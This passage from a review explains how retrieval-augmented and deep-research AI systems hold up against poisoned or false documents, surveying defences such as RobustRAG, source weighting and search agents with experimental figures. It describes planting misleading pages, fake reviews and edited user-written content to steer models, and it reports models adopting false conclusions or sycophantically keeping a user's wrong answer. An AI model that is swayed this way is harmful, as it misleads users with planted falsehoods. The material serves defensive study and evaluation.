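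Six models answered from one document at a time. On the general health questions, GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time without documents, 98.7% with a true one, 43.4% with a false page from the web and 2.6% with the most misleading type of generated page. Only GPT-4.1 received the mixtures, and the table shows its results on general health questions with the most misleading type of page. The questions were phrased to suggest the right answer ("My doctor told me that..."), which should have made them easier.

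| Documents in the prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5 |
| One true | 97.4 |
| One false | 1.7 |
| One true, then one false | 39.1 |
| One false, then one true | 45.0 |
| Eight true passages, two false | 100 |
| Two true passages, eight false | 4.3 |

Adding a true document to a false one raised accuracy from 1.7% to about 40%, and the order of the two made little difference. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence can preserve robustness. Their conclusion fits the mixture with eight true passages, but with one document on each side, GPT-4.1 answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as it did with no documents. It usually gave the false document's answer or no clear answer, even though the contradiction signaled a problem and it could answer most of these questions from memory.

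The results for ten passages are less precise than they look. They are all close to multiples of 1/23, so they probably come from 23 questions. With that few, one answer changes the score by more than four points.

Given eight of the most misleading passages and two true ones, GPT-4.1 answered 25% of the COVID-19 questions correctly, compared with 4.3% of the general health questions. The researchers suggest that developers did more to train their models against misinformation about the pandemic. GPT-4.1 scored about the same on both sets without any passages, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, although greater confidence in the correct answers might.

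In another test, an automatic reranker chose the ten passages from the whole collection. Generated false pages made up about 78% of the collection but supplied 92% to 94% of the chosen passages, so a generator can receive a larger share of false pages than the corpus contains. GPT-4.1 then answered 13.0% of the neutrally worded general health questions correctly. Few real collections contain so many false pages, so this score is not an estimate of everyday performance.

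### Answering from each passage separately

When all passages share one prompt, a false passage can change how the generator reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by splitting the retrieved passages into groups, often of one passage each, and having the generator answer the question separately from each group. The generator can reply "I don't know" if a group contains nothing relevant. RobustRAG ignores those replies and combines the remaining answers.

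For multiple-choice questions, the method takes a majority vote. Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for the right answer and three for one wrong answer. If someone alters one passage that supported the right answer, the vote becomes 6–4 and the right answer still wins. With two altered passages it becomes 5–5, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. The vote can therefore withstand one altered passage, whatever that passage says. In general, if the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$, the result can't change as long as the number of altered passages $m$ satisfies

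$$a-m>b+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Xiang and colleagues mainly consider false passages that someone adds to the results, pushing the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten. This can be easier to withstand. If the two passages pushed out had also supported the wrong answer, the vote would stay at 7–3.

Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. With ten answers and the study's settings for short questions, it keeps the keywords that occur in at least two, which excludes a word like "Fuji" that comes from a single false passage. The generator then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

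To certify a question against one added passage, a program sorts the keywords from the other nine passages. Keywords that occur at least twice are always kept, and those that occur once are kept only if the added passage repeats them. The program generates an answer for every combination of the uncertain keywords and certifies the question if all the answers are correct. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as not certified.

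Another version combines the answers while the generator is writing. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the generator gives each possible next token when it reads each group of documents separately. A single group can change any token's total by at most 1, so it cannot overturn a large enough lead. In long answers, when the lead is small, the method uses the token that the generator would have chosen without documents.

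The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on 100 questions from each set, with ten passages from Google Search. RealtimeQA has questions about the news, and Natural Questions has questions people typed into a search engine. The multiple-choice column uses the simple vote, and the other two use keywords.

| Procedure | Multiple choice (%) | RealtimeQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21 | 2 | 10 |
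| All passages in one prompt | 79 | 61 | 57 |
| RobustRAG | 78 | 64 | 56 |
| RobustRAG, certified against one added passage | 69 | 34 | 31 |

Separating the passages barely reduced performance on clean documents. The certified score is the share of questions that the system will answer correctly no matter what the added passage contains. This score is much lower on open questions, but it is a minimum, so actual results can be better. Adding a false passage to those retrieved for RealtimeQA reduced ordinary Llama 2's accuracy from 61% to 9%, while RobustRAG stayed at 64%.

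The method uses ten prompts, but each is short, so it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary generation in the reported tests. Its certified accuracy fell as the number of false passages grew and reached zero when five of the ten passages were false.

All three models in the study, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, are now old. GPT-4.1 answered every general health question correctly when two of the ten passages in its prompt were false, so a stronger generator may need less help when most of the evidence is true. But GPT-4.1 could already answer most of the health questions without the passages, while Llama 2 could answer almost none of the news questions that way. The two studies therefore don't show whether GPT-4.1 was better at comparing the passages or had just memorized more answers. An ordinary prompt also gives no guarantee about untested false passages.

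A certificate doesn't establish that the winning answer is true. If seven of the ten passages wrongly give Southbridge as the place where the Aster Institute was founded, that answer is as hard to overturn as a correct one with the same support. Xiang and colleagues can report certified accuracy because they know the answers to their test questions and assume that the original passages are uncorrupted.

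### When the answer is spread over several passages

Reading passages separately can also prevent a generator from combining the facts it needs. Suppose a user asks in which country the Aster Institute was founded. One passage says it was founded in Northbridge, and another says which country Northbridge is in. Neither passage answers the question alone, so a generator that reads them separately should reply "I don't know" for each.

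Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, so they don't report how much accuracy the method would lose on questions that need two. A rough calculation suggests the loss could be large. If ten passages are split into groups of $\omega$ and the two needed ones are placed at random, they land in the same group with probability $(\omega-1)/9$, which is 11% for groups of two and 44% for groups of five. Even if they land together and every other group abstains, the right answer wins by only one vote, which one altered passage could undo. With groups of five there are only two groups, so a single false passage can affect half the votes.

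The researchers suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. The guarantees would then have to hold at every step. For Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, 34% of simple questions are certified. At that rate, both steps of a two-step question would be certified only about 12% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. A wrong answer to the first step would also misdirect the search for the second.

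Later methods relax the separation. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for example, draws several overlapping subsets of three texts from the eight retrieved and merges them into one context for the generator. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is false, and a random subset of three excludes it 62.5% of the time. With two false texts, a subset excludes both only 36% of the time. If a question needs two particular texts together, only 11% of the subsets contain both, so this kind of sampling doesn't remove the difficulty of combining texts.

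*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions between documents instead. It treats the documents as points in a network, connects any two that a language model judges to contradict each other, and searches for the largest set in which no two are connected. Because the documents in this set are consistent, the generator can receive them in one prompt and combine facts from several of them. For a question about which country the Aster Institute is in, the passages about the institute and about Northbridge could both remain in the set.

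The result depends on how well the system detects contradictions. The paper's simulations assume that the detector wrongly reports a contradiction between 5% of pairs of true documents, misses 20% or 40% of the contradictions between a true and a false document, and makes these errors at random. In practice, the detector could miss every contradiction between one carefully worded false document and the true ones. And if six of ten documents support the same false answer and the other four support the true one, the largest consistent set will usually be the six false documents.

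### How much a vote adds

The value of a vote depends on how reliable the documents are and whether their errors are independent. If five documents are each right with probability $p$, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

For $p$ = 70% this gives 83.7%, so the vote is more accurate than any single document. For $p$ = 40% it gives 31.7%, which is worse than picking one document at random, because voting also strengthens a false answer when the documents tend to support it.

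Copying reduces the effect. The next table shows how often the majority is right when some of the five documents repeat the same source.

| Origin of the five documents | Each source right 70% of the time | Each source right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| Two documents copy one source | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| Three documents copy one source | 70.0% | 40.0% |
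| All five copy one source | 70.0% | 40.0% |

If three of the five documents copy the same source, that source decides the majority vote by itself. Voting then adds nothing, even though the system appears to have five pieces of evidence. The same problem arises when ten web pages repeat a single press release, and a certificate based on their vote margin will overstate how much would have to go wrong to change the answer.

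Errors do less harm when the wrong documents disagree with each other. Suppose again that five independent documents are each right 40% of the time, but every wrong document names a different city. The right answer then needs only two votes to win, so it wins 66% of the time, compared with 31.7% when all the wrong documents name the same city. Typing mistakes usually differ between documents, but documents that copy a mistake repeat the same wrong answer.

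The generator is another source of shared errors, even when the documents are independent. RobustRAG has the same model read every passage, so if the model tends to misread a certain phrase, it may do so in several passages. The model's memory can also influence all the separate answers in the same direction.

### The majority limit

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves a limit on rules that choose an answer by counting answers. It studies groups of language-model agents, some of which are privately instructed to favour a wrong answer. Proposition 1 covers rules that look only at the final answers and treat all agents and all possible answers alike. No such rule can be right more than half the time whenever a minority of agents is corrupted and also be right at least half the time when a slight majority is corrupted.

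The proof works like the argument about two worlds with the same prompt. Suppose three of five agents answer "Southbridge" and two answer "Northbridge". The rule would have to choose Southbridge with probability above one half if the two are corrupted, and Northbridge with probability at least one half if the three are corrupted. It can't meet both requirements, because it sees the same five answers in both cases.

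The same reasoning applies to documents if the system takes one answer from each and only counts them. A more capable generator can read each passage more accurately, but it can't change what a 3–2 count means. This limit doesn't apply if the system has a reason to trust one source more than another, if the generator's memory supports one of the answers, or if the system examines the reasoning behind the answers.

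*The Consensus Trap* has agents take turns writing a single response, each adding a short piece of text. In the paper's example, most agents recommend a sponsored hotel, but one adds that the hotel has too few rooms for the group. The next agents read this objection before they write, so it can influence the outcome in a way that a minority vote can't. The full method produces several such responses and takes a vote among them.

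A second proposition gives a condition for this to work. Let $R$ be the smallest average improvement from an honest agent's turn and $D$ the largest average damage from a corrupted agent's turn, both measured on the same scale of error. The expected error falls over a full round if the corrupted share $\rho$ satisfies

$$\rho<\frac{R}{R+D}$$

With three corrupted agents out of five, the two honest turns must remove more error than the three corrupted turns add, so $2R$ must exceed $3D$. If an honest turn removes at least 3 units of error and a corrupted one adds at most 1, the group improves on average. If the two effects are equally strong, the group gets worse on average.

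The paper tests this with five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B, on six sets of problems in mathematics, logic and object tracking. It reports substantially higher accuracy than voting when most agents were corrupted. When only a minority were corrupted, accuracy was similar to voting on average, at least when the misleading instruction was phrased as advice.

These problems suit the method because an honest agent can point to a wrong equation and the others can check it. In the Aster Institute example, the agents have nothing similar to check, because each can only repeat the passage it has read, whether Northbridge or Southbridge. The tests also used misleading instructions rather than false documents, so they don't show how the method would work in a retrieval-augmented system.

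The approach also gives up RobustRAG's protection. RobustRAG keeps passages apart so that a false one can't influence the answers drawn from the others. Agents that write one response together must read each other's text, so false statements can spread as easily as corrections.

### Giving some sources more weight

If some sources are known to be more reliable than others, a system can do better than a simple count. For two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and independent errors, the best rule gives each source a weight that depends on its probability $p_i$ of being right:

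$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The rule, which is standard in statistics, adds up the weights for each answer and chooses the larger total. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The rule should therefore choose the first source's answer even if five of the second kind disagree with it, since their weights total only 2.03.

The generator's memory can count as one of the sources. If its memory is right 90% of the time and each document 70% (a weight of 0.85), the generator should keep its own answer when four documents contradict it and two support it, but switch when the margin against it reaches three documents. GPT-4.1 seems to have weighted its sources very differently in the health study. Its memory was right on over 90% of the questions, but it answered wrongly more than half the time when given one true and one false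 document, which should have cancelled each other out.

The benefit of weighting sources depends on how well the system can estimate their reliability, and wrong weights can give worse results than equal ones. Suppose a system estimates that one source is right 90% of the time and five others are each right 60% of the time, but the first is really right only 50% of the time. The overrated source decides every answer, so the system is also right 50% of the time. A simple majority of the other five would be right 68% of the time.

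Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, estimate it from agreement. Their system, SecureCollaRAG, sends a question to several independent sources, such as different hospitals, and links the documents that resemble each other. A trained neural network then gives each document a credibility score based on its content and its links. When a score is in an uncertain range, a language model checks the document for violations of common sense. The system discards documents with low scores and updates its opinion of each source $j$ after every round $t$:

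$$r_j^{(t+1)}=\beta\,r_j^{(t)}+(1-\beta)\,\bar c_j^{(t)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the source's reliability, $\bar c_j$ is the average credibility of its latest documents, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the reliability changes. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and a source with a reliability of 0.9 starts supplying documents that score 0.1, its reliability would still be above 0.5 after six rounds. A good record protects a source from one unlucky score, but it also lets an outdated source keep its influence for a while.

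The framework aims to keep the chance of accepting a malicious document below a chosen limit $\delta$ if fewer than half of the sources are malicious and they act independently. Wang and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for needing a similar honest majority. Counting sources instead of passages is an improvement, because one source can't outvote the others by supplying many passages, but the framework still depends on an honest majority.

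A low $\delta$ is also not enough, since a system could reach it by rejecting every document. A useful filter must also keep most of the good documents, which it can do only if good and bad documents receive clearly different scores. This is easier under the threat that Wang and colleagues define, because their attackers try to make the generator produce harmful or forbidden content, and such documents may stand out from the rest. But a page that replaces Northbridge with Southbridge resembles the true page in almost every way, and common sense is no help in deciding which city is correct.

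Agreement can also mislead when the majority is out of date. If one hospital has adopted new guidance and nine still use the old version, the new documents will differ most from the rest. A system that treats agreement as a sign of credibility may give the new documents lower scores and then rate that hospital as less credible in later rounds.

### Scoring individual facts

A document can contain ten true sentences and one false one, so filtering by a single score for the whole document may discard too much or too little. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual statements. A language model breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Aster Institute; founded in; Northbridge". Another model rates how credible each statement is. When a question arrives, the system selects statements that are relevant and credible and links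 them into chains, one step at a time. It keeps the most promising chains and gives them to the generator.

This addresses the main weakness of reading passages separately, because the statements about the Aster Institute and Northbridge can form a single chain even when they come from different documents. Jiang and colleagues report that, after they added misinformation to the documents, the method did better than earlier ones on three sets of questions that require several facts.

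With ideal credibility scores, the system would never choose a false statement over a true one. Estimated scores contain errors, which compound over several steps. If the system chooses the true statement over a false one 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, a two-step chain is free of false statements 81% of the time and a four-step chain 66%. A system that looks accurate on single facts can therefore fail often on questions that take several steps.

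The estimates also come from a language model, which rates the statements before any question arrives. It can reject a false statement about the Eiffel Tower's location because it learned the location in training. For statements about a private company or an event after its training, it must rely mostly on whether they sound plausible. Such credibility scores are mostly another way to use a model's parametric knowledge. A model with more of this knowledge could improve them, even if the generator stays the same.

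### Returning more than one answer

A system that can't tell which sources are honest can return several candidate answers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) presents a method for organisations that keep their documents separate, such as hospitals. Each organisation scores the possible answers using its own documents. A central system then combines the scores and returns a set of answers. This set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, as long as no more than a declared number of organisations report false scores.

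Every organisation first scores practice questions with known answers, where lower scores mean more plausible answers. The method then considers every group of organisations that could be the honest ones. It sets a cutoff for each group from that group's practice scores, and keeps a new answer if at least one group's average score for it is low enough to meet that group's cutoff.

In the paper's example, 16 organisations choose which of copper, wood, glass and rubber conducts electricity, and up to two may report false scores. The 14 honest organisations score the correct answers to the practice questions 0. On the new question, they score copper 0 and wood 0.1. The other two report 0.8 on every practice question and 0.9 for every option on the new question. Every organisation's score for wood is 0.1 higher than its practice score, so no group supports wood, and the method returns only copper.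 Simpler methods can take the cutoff from one group and the score from another, and they return both copper and wood.

Declaring a cautiously high number of dishonest organisations adds relatively few answers. In simulations, raising the declared number from two to six added about 0.2 answers per question on average, compared with about one for a simpler method. Simply averaging the scores could miss the target probability.

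Returning a set also changes what the majority limit means. When three sources firmly support Southbridge and two support Northbridge, a system that allows for three dishonest sources can keep both answers. The user then has to choose between them, and a set that contains every option doesn't help with that choice. The guarantee also holds only on average, across questions that resemble the practice ones. It assumes that nobody tampers with the honest organisations' documents, so false documents must come from no more than the declared number of bad sources.

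## Searching again and checking sources

Methods for combining documents can use only the pages that the retriever returned. A search agent is a language model that can run searches while it works on an answer, so it can look for more pages.

### How the loop works

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a typical loop. The model writes out its reasoning about the question. When it needs a fact, it writes a search query, and the software pauses the model, runs the query and adds the retrieved passages to the prompt. The model then judges whether the passages answer the question and, if they don't, writes a different query. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the maximum number of steps.

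*Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" to show how retrieval can go wrong. The agent needs both birth dates, but a loosely worded query can return a page about Henry II of England. Unless the model notices the mismatch and searches again with the full name, it will compare Hoyer with the wrong person.

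Searching again is more than better generation because it changes the evidence, and so can raise the limit on what the answer can contain. The generator's part is to notice that something is wrong, write a query that finds better evidence, revise its answer and stop searching. The chance of correcting an error is the product of these steps:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{notice})\; P(\text{find}\mid\text{notice})\; P(\text{revise}\mid\text{find})\; P(\text{finish}\mid\text{revise})$$

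If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the previous ones have succeeded, the agent corrects only 41% of its errors. A better generator can improve all four steps, but it can't help when the page the agent needs doesn't exist.

### Where corrections fail

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested the later steps separately. It used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions that each require several facts and a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents contain the evidence. Each model first answered from memory. When the answer was wrong, the researchers put it back into the conversation as if the model had already given it to the user. The errors therefore came from the models' own memory, not from false documents.

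In the first test, the models couldn't search but received passages that contained the right answer, with or without the earlier wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The questions differ between models because each model had made different errors.

| Model | No earlier answer | Model's wrong answer, stated confidently | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
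| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

When the evidence was in the prompt, three of the four models nearly always dropped their own wrong answer, but Nemotron often kept it. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed, while Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 49% of cases.

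In the second test, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron had to search for themselves. Each search listed five pages with a title and a short preview, and the agent could open any of them. The researchers then made the task easier by either putting the right page at the top of the first results or placing the decisive passage in the prompt. The ranges in the table cover runs with and without the earlier wrong answer.

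| Help given | Nemotron opened or received a decisive source | Qwen3.5 opened or received a decisive source | Gain in accuracy, Nemotron (points) | Gain in accuracy, Qwen3.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8–19% | 24–32% | – | – |
| Right page listed first | 38–46% | 36–40% | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| Decisive passage in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 26.0 | 57.1 |

Even with the right page at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. This test used only 25 or 26 questions, so the estimated gains are imprecise, and Nemotron's 10.0-point gain could be due to chance. A larger comparison with 100 questions also suggests that finding the right documents is not enough. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found 8.6 points more of the right documents, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points.

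Nemotron also returned no answer in 19 of the 51 runs in which it had the decisive passage from the start, because it kept searching until it had used all 20 rounds. With the same passages and no search tool, it answered correctly 89% of the time. Being able to search again can therefore make a model less accurate when it already has the evidence it needs. A small part of the accuracy gap between the two setups was due to formatting, since the scoring program rejected answers in bold type.

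An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to open a page, repeated a wrong answer or never stopped searching, although each failure needs a different fix. Pagadala and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answer misdirected the search. On average, both agents found the right pages at least as often with the wrong answer in the conversation as without it. But its presence raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 gave that answer from 2% to 10%, and Nemotron's rate from 3% to 21%. Eight of Qwen3.5's ten repeated errors came from runs in which the right page was in the search results, but it opened the page in only three of those runs.

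### Recovering from a failed first search

PRO-Step is also the name of a method for training agents to search better. An earlier system, Search-R1, learns only from whether its final answer is right. This rewards answers that are right by luck after a bad search, and when an answer is wrong, the model gets no signal about which step caused the error. Kim and colleagues trained a second model to judge each step, checking its logic and whether the retrieved passages support it. They did not remove steps that came after a mistake from the training data, because a revised query can still correct the search. The agent then learned from pairs of better and worse steps taken from the same starting point.

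The next table covers questions where the first search missed the needed passage and a later search found it. It shows the percentage of final answers that exactly matched the expected answer. A fifth set had too few such cases to be informative.

| Question set | Search-R1 | PRO-Step |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.3 | 54.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.4 | 52.8 |
| PopQA | 44.6 | 49.6 |
| MuSiQue | 38.4 | 38.5 |

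Roughly half of the answers were still wrong after the agent had found the passage. Some of these may be correct but worded differently, and many of the questions need more than one passage. But the table leaves out every question for which no later search succeeded, so the overall recovery rate is lower.

Each system is scored on its own set of failed searches, which makes the comparison less reliable. PRO-Step's advantage also doesn't seem specific to recovering from failed searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it led by 5.4 points after a failed first search and by 12.1 points after a successful one.

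In these cases the first search left a gap that a model can notice, but a false passage leaves no gap. This matters for PyRAG, a system built by Shi and colleagues that turns a question into a short program, which retrieves passages and answers one sub-question at a time. If a step returns "unknown" or "cannot answer", the program repeats the retrieval with ten passages instead of five. This happened for about 20% of the questions in a sample of 100.

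PyRAG searches again if no passage mentions where the Aster Institute was founded, because its answer is then "unknown". If a passage gives Southbridge as the location, PyRAG answers "Southbridge" and doesn't search again, even if the passage is wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but didn't measure how often it occurs. Yigit-Sert found that models' wrong answers are worded more firmly when the passages are false, which suggests that any agent that searches again only when it is unsure will do so mainly when evidence is missing, not when it is false.

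The error can also misdirect later searches. If the user wants to know the country, the program next looks up Southbridge, and the final answer is wrong even if every later step works as intended.

### Complex pipelines and weaker retrievers

Many systems run more searches without waiting for a sign of trouble. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues) tested whether extra searching makes up for a weaker retriever. The study combined 15 retrieval set-ups with four ways of producing a report, all using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The main test used 19 report requests and a corpus of more than ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian.

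The researchers measured each report's coverage, the share of the needed facts that it includes with a citation to a document containing them. The table shows how strongly this correlates with how well each retrieval set-up covers the needed facts. A correlation near 1 means that better retrieval reliably goes with better reports, and one near 0 means that retrieval quality makes little difference.

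| Pipeline | Correlation with retrieval quality | Coverage with plain keyword search | Best coverage with any retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, one query | 0.81 | 44.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT Researcher, three queries | 0.49 | 52.7% | 59.9% |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.46 | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.29 | 49.0% | 57.4% |

Running ten queries made up for much of the weakness of keyword search. With the same weak retriever, Bullet List scored 12 points higher on fact coverage than the one-query pipeline and came within about four points of that pipeline's best result.

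LangGraph, the only pipeline that reads what it has found and searches again for what is missing, depended least on the retriever. But its best score was lower than the best scores of the other three pipelines. It reached that score with reranked keyword search, and one of the stronger retrieval set-ups gave it no more coverage than plain keyword search did. With only 19 requests, some of this may be noise. A low correlation shows only that the retriever matters less, either because the pipeline makes up for bad retrieval or because it fails to use good retrieval. Samuel and colleagues answer the question of whether a pipeline can compensate with "Potentially, but it is not guaranteed."

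LangGraph's model also adapted its queries to the retriever, using exact words for keyword search and broader concepts for embedding search. This helps the generator find missing information, but the experiment included no planted falsehoods, so it did not test whether adapting queries helps against corrupted evidence. Ten queries on different aspects of a subject can still find ten pages that share an error.

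### Deep research with misleading pages

Deep-research systems make the most extensive use of repeated searching. They split a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report with citations. A single false page might seem unlikely to influence a report produced this way.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose one false conclusion and added documents supporting it to the pages the systems could search. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. The table gives averages over the six combinations of system and model.

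| Condition | Reports adopting the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| No misleading document | 0 |
| One misleading document | 54.7 |
| Three | 61.0 |
| Five | 58.3 |
| Introduced before the research starts | 40.5 |
| Introduced during the research | 44.2 |
| Introduced just before the final writing | 85.5 |

The zero in the first row is unsurprising, because a system is unlikely to reach such a specific false conclusion by itself, and the reports may still have contained other errors. The increase from zero to 54.7% shows that a single document was often enough to produce that conclusion. Adding more documents made little difference, and neither did the document's position in the search results.

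The timing results are the best evidence that continued searching helps. When a false document arrived early, the systems had time to find other pages, and they adopted its conclusion less than half as often as when it arrived just before the writing. They may have rejected the document, or newer material may only have crowded it out. Even with early arrival, the systems still adopted the false conclusion in about 40% of the reports.

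The models could identify these documents as misleading when asked. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including the three tested, had all classified it as misleading. As with outdated medical advice, a model can judge a document correctly in one prompt and follow it in another. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, ranked highest of the three for general capability, adopted the false conclusion in 60% of its WebThinker reports, compared with 55% for Intern-S1-Pro, the lowest-ranked.

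In DeerFlow, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion when no checks were added. An instruction to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources lowered the range to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead lowered it to 20–58%. Using both checks gave 15–62%, but for Intern-S1-Pro the combination worked less well than either check alone. The second agent searched the same pages as the first, including the misleading ones, so it could find the original false document and treat it as confirmation.

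Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one misleading document and in 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its web results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. A system may reasonably trust its user's files more than web pages, so these figures may overstate the risk from web pages. Adoption fell from 54% when the documents were attributed to prestigious institutions to 8% when they were attributed to obscure ones.

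### Checking a product that doesn't exist

In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and test the same weakness in a closed environment. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions using a corpus of 72,039 real web pages and 770 pages that promoted invented brands.

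The pages made the same false claims as bare statements, inside ordinary-looking guides or reviews, or with apparent supporting evidence such as ratings and certificates. The table shows how often six of the agents recommended an invented brand after it appeared in their search results, with and without a prompt warning them about manipulated pages.

| Agent | Bare claim (%) | Apparent support (%) | Bare claim, with warning (%) | Apparent support, with warning (%) |
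|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.6 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53.1 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 48.1 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59.4 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Apparent support made most agents easier to mislead. The warning helped Kimi K3 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8 27B did much better than Qwen3.5 397B, an older model about 15 times its size.

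Bi and colleagues also compared repeated searching with answering after a single search, using Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B. Both models recommended the invented brands less often when they could keep searching, with or without the warning, but they didn't become reliably better at identifying what was wrong with the evidence. Switching on explicit reasoning lowered both agents' error rates by 9 to 20 points, so reasoning seems useful when an agent can also search for evidence to check a claim against.

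Without the warning, agents checked the brand in only about 2% of runs, meaning that they searched specifically for it and then opened a new, independent page. The warning raised this to 17%, added an average of 1.8 searches or page openings per question and made the answers slightly less useful. Agents checked about equally often for all three kinds of page, yet with the warning they still recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of runs with bare claims and 38.6% with apparent support. In only 23 warned runs did the agent accept the brand early and check it later. It reversed that acceptance in 17 of them, which is encouraging, but 23 runs are too few to show how well checking works.

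This measure may miss some good checks. An invented brand has no independent pages, so the most informative result of a search is that nothing turns up. A real fitness tracker would normally appear in shops and in reviews that its maker didn't write. An agent that drew the right conclusion from finding nothing would not count as having checked unless it also opened a new page with relevant content. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence about the Aster Institute, because few people write about where a small institute was founded.

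### Many searches, few sources

An agent that runs dozens of searches may still rely on a handful of pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured this with 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, medicine and product recommendations. For a page $u$ and a set $Q$ of related questions, its recurrence is the share of questions for which the agent's searches return it:

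$$\rho(u;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[u\in R(q)\right]$$

Here $R(q)$ is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question $q$. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared certain products, so the video's recurrence was 1. Across the three open systems in the study, 17% to 23% of retrieved pages came from sites where the public can post or edit, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Such sites accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations.

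The researchers then simulated a change to one frequently retrieved page, without altering the live web. The search returned the changed excerpt in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the product or other name that the excerpt promoted. If both ranges describe the same runs, between about 22% and 39% of all reports would mention the name. However, the paper's abstract describes 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the changed text, so the overall rate is uncertain. In a separate simulation with 460 questions about dietary supplements, the reports recommended an invented compound 10% of the time.

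Excluding all user-written pages blocked the false text but made the reports worse. Simple automatic checks for unusual text didn't reliably detect the false text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the diversity gained by running many searches doesn't alone make a system safe.

### When synthetic pages fill the results

Even pages with different addresses and wording may not be independent. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using 1,000 questions and ten Google results for each. They had a small model, GPT-5 nano, write two kinds of additional pages. The optimised pages combined material from the original results into articles designed to rank well. The adversarial pages ignored the originals and contained deliberately altered facts.

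A larger model, GPT-5 mini, compared every page with the known answer. It judged 51.69% of the original pages correct, 66.79% of the optimised ones and 38.44% of the adversarial ones. The optimised pages probably scored highest because an article compiled from several sources is more likely to contain the answer than any single source. GPT-5 nano may also have added facts from its training data.

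The researchers gradually added 20 synthetic pages to the ten originals for each question, until two thirds of the pages were synthetic. The next table compares the results before and after, for a keyword ranker and a language model ranker.

| Added pages | Ranker | Synthetic share of the top ten (%) | Correct answers before (%) | Correct answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Keyword | 81.0 | 68.2 | 67.7 |
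| Optimised | Language model | 80.0 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Adversarial | Keyword | 19.0 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial | Language model | 0.1 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

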